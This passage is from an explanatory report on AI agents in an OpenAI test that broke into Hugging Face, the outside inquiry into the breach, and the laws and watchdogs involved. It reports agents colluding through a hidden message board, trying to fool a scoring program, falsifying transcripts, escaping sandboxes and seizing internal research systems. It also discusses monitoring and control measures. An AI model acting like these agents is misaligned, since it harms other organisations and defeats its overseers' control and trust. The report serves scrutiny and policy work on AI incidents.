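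The inquiry also changed the account of why the agents attacked. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" that broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most joined the attack to learn about the scoring program so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

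Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she started, including the number of agents and their goals. Some of this became public without her. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had collaborated for months through a hidden message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two sides also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the outside report, still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because of how they expected to be scored. The falsified transcripts are a clearer addition by the outside report, since OpenAI's post does not mention them.

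### What it cost

Six days was too short to read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each had contained just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, three people reading eight hours a day would have needed more than seven years to read them all.

The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although this OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to point out that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but admit they might not have noticed if it had.

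The need to keep OpenAI's goodwill also influenced the report. METR wants companies to call in outsiders after serious accidents, and a report that embarrassed OpenAI might have discouraged other companies from doing so. The investigators write that they were conscious of this danger and that it "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments on matters other than secrecy, but they stand by their conclusions.

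This is unusually candid, and it confirms part of the argument that critics who depend on a company soften what they write. How much the investigators softened the report is unknown, because the drafts are private. Cotra was blunter under her own name that week, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating of six months earlier. The joint report keeps to its seven questions, but that difference may not be due to OpenAI, since her co-investigators may not share her view.

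The redactions seem to have done less harm. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. The investigators paraphrased many of the others. They state that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

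### Was it independent?

Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, approved every question, supplied the evidence and could remove anything it wanted from the report. It could then tell the public that independent researchers had looked into the incident. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

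The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions, because they kept the inquiry away from OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI discloses in its technical report that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test that would later produce the attack, and those on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and made some repairs. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the break-in came within a week.

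The decision of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done. Between 13 and 19 July, outside those dates, agents went on to take over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser.

The investigators reply that they published the limits of their work, that OpenAI was forthcoming, and that bringing in outsiders so early sets an "excellent precedent". They could also argue that a watchdog without access would have had no transcripts, and that if they had quit over the scope, the public would have had only OpenAI's version.

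The team did have some leverage, though, because OpenAI had publicly announced the inquiry on 29 July. It got more evidence by threatening, perhaps unintentionally, to describe what it had as incomplete. There is no sign that it used this leverage to widen the questions.

### How an accident investigator works

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already has this role for plane crashes and other major transport accidents, and it works on very different terms from the outside investigation of OpenAI's incident.

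| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to share | Can subpoena records and witnesses, and inspect wreckage |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The NTSB decides, and must look for the probable cause |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on trade secrets |
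| Company staff | Prepared the data and answered questions | Can join as "parties", under the NTSB's direction |

With a subpoena, the investigators could have demanded the fuller set of transcripts in July instead of waiting until mid-August. But a subpoena helps only if investigators know what to ask for. The METR and Redwood team relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain what the data contained and how OpenAI had collected it. The NTSB needs similar help, because its staff can't know every aircraft as well as the people who built it.

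The NTSB gets that help through its party system. It can invite the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to lend it technical experts, but it bars their lawyers and insurers. The experts help establish the facts, and the parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB does the analysis and writes the report without them. It can also remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash after the company released information about the crash without approval. Scholz recommended much the same combination of cooperation and penalties for cheating.

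Parties also watch one another. An airline has an incentive to point out a fault in the aircraft, and the manufacturer to point out a mistake by the crew. In Milgrom and Roberts' model, such opposed parties reveal the truth if both can see the evidence. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face would have been an obvious party. It had its own records of the attack and counted about 17,600 automated actions in them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

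The NTSB's control over the scope of the investigation would have made the largest difference. Investigators looking for a probable cause could hardly avoid asking why staff let a test continue after an alert. The difference in publication is smaller than it looks, because American law restricts what the NTSB may reveal about trade secrets. The agency can still publish them to protect health and safety after hearing the company's objections, and it makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI decided for itself what to publish.

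An NTSB for AI would have weaknesses too. The NTSB can't fine a company or order a repair. It makes recommendations, and the transport secretary must by law reply within 90 days to any addressed to that office. Its full investigations often take more than a year, which is very slow for AI, whereas METR and Redwood published four weeks after they started. But the NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same before completing a full investigation.

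Nobody can use NTSB reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies a reason to be open with the agency. An AI investigator might need a similar rule. Without one, a company's lawyers would have a reason to tell staff to say as little as possible.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI restricted its research systems as soon as it discovered the break-in, before the outside investigators arrived. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced larger changes on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

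OpenAI had also extended its monitoring. Automated systems now check the actions and reasoning of its more capable models during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

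On 26 August OpenAI added plans to set clearer rules on who can stop a test and to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It was also rewriting its safety framework, although it had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the system was tested on a known case. It is much less certain that it would catch agents that behave differently, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. An earlier alert is also an intermediate outcome, because staff would still have to act on it to prevent a breach.

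The outside inquiry deserves little credit for OpenAI's response. OpenAI's plan is based on its own investigation, and in its August announcement the company attributed the slowdown to the incident itself and to evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The outside investigators were not asked to recommend fixes. They may still have had some private influence, because OpenAI had seen four drafts of their report by 18 August and writes that their work "informed its own analysis". But neither side names a safety measure that came from the inquiry.

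The effect of publicity is harder to rule out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started. But if the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, before the conference talk and the outside report made the details public. The first restrictions came even earlier, which suggests that the shock of the incident was enough to start the changes, even if something else kept them going.

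The inquiry had a clearer effect on people outside OpenAI. Platformer reports that alarmed reactions spread within hours of the inquiry's publication, and that it added to a debate over whether lawmakers should create ways to slow AI development. An account from OpenAI alone might have had the same effect, but it would have been less convincing to people who distrust the company.

### METR's proposal for future incidents

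On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its view of how AI incidents should be investigated. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its May report on four companies.

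As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, what safeguards were in place, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
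- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour

In some cases they might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, the team got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. It could not run the main model, search the training data or assess the fixes.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry fits the description of this narrower first stage. Skilled people may be harder to find than money for the later stages, since $400,000 of computing is a small sum for a frontier developer.

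The proposal is addressed to the companies, so it leaves open who decides which incidents are serious enough to investigate. Airlines don't make that decision, because the law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents. A similar rule for AI could require an investigation whenever a company's agents enter another organisation's systems without permission.

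## Watchdogs without inside access, and the laws they invoke

Watchdogs can't compel evidence as an accident investigator can, and AI companies don't invite them in as they do METR, so they have to work from public information. Until recently, a company that broke a published safety promise risked little more than embarrassment. But since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

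### Checking promises against documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, compares AI companies' promises with what they later do. Much of its evidence comes from system cards, the reports companies publish when they release a model. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to apply a certain safeguard to any model above some level of danger. If the company rates a new model above that level in the system card but doesn't mention the safeguard, the watchdog can challenge it in public. The omission suggests that the company broke its promise, but the company may have used the safeguard without reporting it.

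AI Lab Watch caught xAI in a similar way. In August 2025 xAI published a new safety policy and almost immediately violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly", and The Information confirmed the breach from company documents. xAI kept the model on the market, and there is no public sign that the finding changed how it tests or releases models. The breach was not illegal, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Customers who wanted a fast coding tool also had little reason to care about the policy, whereas the errors that *Gender Shades* exposed were faults in the product itself.

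The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts set the grades using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The edition current in July 2026 covered nine companies and, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger levels. A reader of only the current frameworks could easily miss this, since the new versions don't show which promises were deleted.

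### What a score measures

Buck Shlegeris describes two ways a watchdog can score a company that discloses little. It can use its best guess, but then a company doing worse than the watchdog would guess gains by staying silent. Or it can mark the company down, as AI Lab Watch did with Google's security. That gives the company a reason to disclose more, but the score is no longer a fair estimate of risk, and the company can tell anyone with inside knowledge that the watchdog has no idea what is going on. The Google DeepMind staff who doubted AI Lab Watch's score could otherwise have used it to push for better security internally.

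In Milgrom and Roberts' model, the two options lead to the same score, because a sophisticated judge assumes the worst of a silent company. But companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet about security, since the details could help an attacker. Suppose companies' security is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Half of them never discuss it, however good it is, and the other half disclose it whenever this would raise their score. The fair estimate for a silent company is then about 4. A watchdog that gave every silent company 0 would be far too harsh on most of them.

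A watchdog could avoid this by publishing separate scores for openness and the likely level of risk. Shlegeris also points out that scores that let readers compare companies are good for putting pressure on them, but make the companies less willing to share private information. That reluctance matters less to a watchdog than to METR, because companies share so little with watchdogs anyway.

### What SB 53 requires

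SB 53 applies most strictly to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

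Watchdogs see only part of what companies have to produce.

| What the law requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public |
| A report with each new model, including a summary of risk assessments | The public |
| Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | State officials |
| A report of any critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Officials, with an anonymised public summary each year from 2027 |

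Companies may redact the public documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. But they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. These rules are stricter than METR's practice in its report on four companies, which left some redactions unmarked.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have treated her the same way without the report. These protections don't cover tips to journalists or watchdogs.

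A violation of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the strictest rules cover. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. A watchdog can report an incident to the state's emergency services office, as any member of the public can, but the law provides only that the office "may" review such reports. Tripartism would let a public interest group see the confidential reports, join the state's discussions with a company and sue if the state does nothing, but SB 53 gives a watchdog none of these powers.

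### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and this was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company wasn't sure the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

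For a High model, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives staff or sabotages research when the company uses it widely. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put the second kind in place, and accused the company of breaking its framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety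 law*).

OpenAI's own system card supports the Midas Project on several points. In it, OpenAI admits that its wording could suggest that every High model needs the safeguards. It also admits that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would have been inadequate if the framework had required the safeguards. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the framework required them.

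The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. American government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, but the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure this well.

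A court would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. It also doesn't specify whether an unclear promise should count against the company that wrote it. Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks if courts accept ambiguity as a defence, and a reason to promise less if courts don't.

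The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, the office had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's reading of its framework, because OpenAI had already explained that reading in the system card it published with the model.

The complaint looked stronger after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Johnston told Fortune that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring. Stronger safeguards in February might not have prevented the attack, because the Midas Project's complaint concerned models that staff use widely and the attack came from a test. But the Midas Project had pointed out a weakness in OpenAI's internal safeguards five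 months before the attack, using only public documents.

In the same month, Johnston and Calvin argued that the model behind the attack had probably reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have used the most severe kind. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked OpenAI whether the model was Critical. OpenAI did not answer directly, and a watchdog cannot force it to answer.

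### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can't punish outside watchdogs by withdrawing access they don't have, but it can make their criticism expensive. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional business. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had questioned the plan.

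Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home that August, while he and his wife were having dinner. It covered his private messages about SB 53, a bill then before the legislature that Encode supported. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know who funded the Midas Project and which journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees the group had spoken to about the plan.

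Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask whether he funded the group. But the Midas Project hadn't taken part in the case, and both groups denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's explanation also doesn't account for OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit.

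The subpoenas caused difficulties for small groups. A judge can narrow or cancel a subpoena, but the group needs a lawyer to ask. Johnston said insurers became unwilling to cover the Midas Project. Encode refused to hand over Calvin's messages, and Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter. The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that they did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

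Both groups were still criticising OpenAI in 2026. This is only weak evidence that retaliation fails, because groups that stayed quiet to avoid a subpoena would go unnoticed.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two require a death or injury, and another requires a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The attack killed or injured no one and did not cause damage on that scale.

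The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the exclusion covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR and Redwood later found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A lawyer could argue that this triggered the duty to report, but would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

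In August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but might not cover agents that took over only the company's own systems. Calvin welcomed the proposal because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

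### What a state can demand

State officials have powers that a watchdog lacks. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September.

On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older and broader laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies,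 much as the Midas Project had claimed in February.

The investigation led OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. METR and Redwood could not have established this, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only one attack.

In other respects the state seems to have got less than the invited investigators. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR and Redwood had received about 1,300 transcripts and help from nine OpenAI researchers. This fits the warning that a company facing a hostile critic will hand over as little as it can. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the state asked about every incident and OpenAI knew that anything it disclosed might end up in court. The account of OpenAI's answers also comes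 from the state, which is now suing the company. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more, whereas METR and Redwood could only have reported a refusal.

According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has dealt constructively with his office. The state wants money and an order that would stop OpenAI from testing models in this way. Such an order could affect safety more directly than a $1 million penalty under SB 53, but no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

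### Critics who sue for themselves

Four days before Bonta's lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI companies. The advocacy groups' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't understand. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development.

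The groups are using the unfair competition law because, unlike SB 53, it lets private parties sue. But a private party must have lost money or property because of the practice it objects to. In 2023 California's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this test if it has to divert staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. A watchdog that spends staff time responding to AI incidents might therefore qualify, though no court has ruled on this in an AI case.

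Even if the groups have standing, they are asking for a great deal. A settlement on safer testing might not satisfy them, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry before a trial. The suit could still produce useful evidence if it lasts long enough for the groups to demand internal documents.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has stronger rules than California. Under its AI Act, companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

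By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies over their agents' escapes, possibly before the end of the month.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This defence wouldn't fully cover OpenAI, because about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released. But the attack took place a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which may give OpenAI another defence.

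Watchdogs have little formal role in this system either. Under the Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model have the right to complain to the Commission about the model's supplier, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A watchdog can send its evidence to the Commission or try to persuade the panel, but it has no right to make the Commission investigate.
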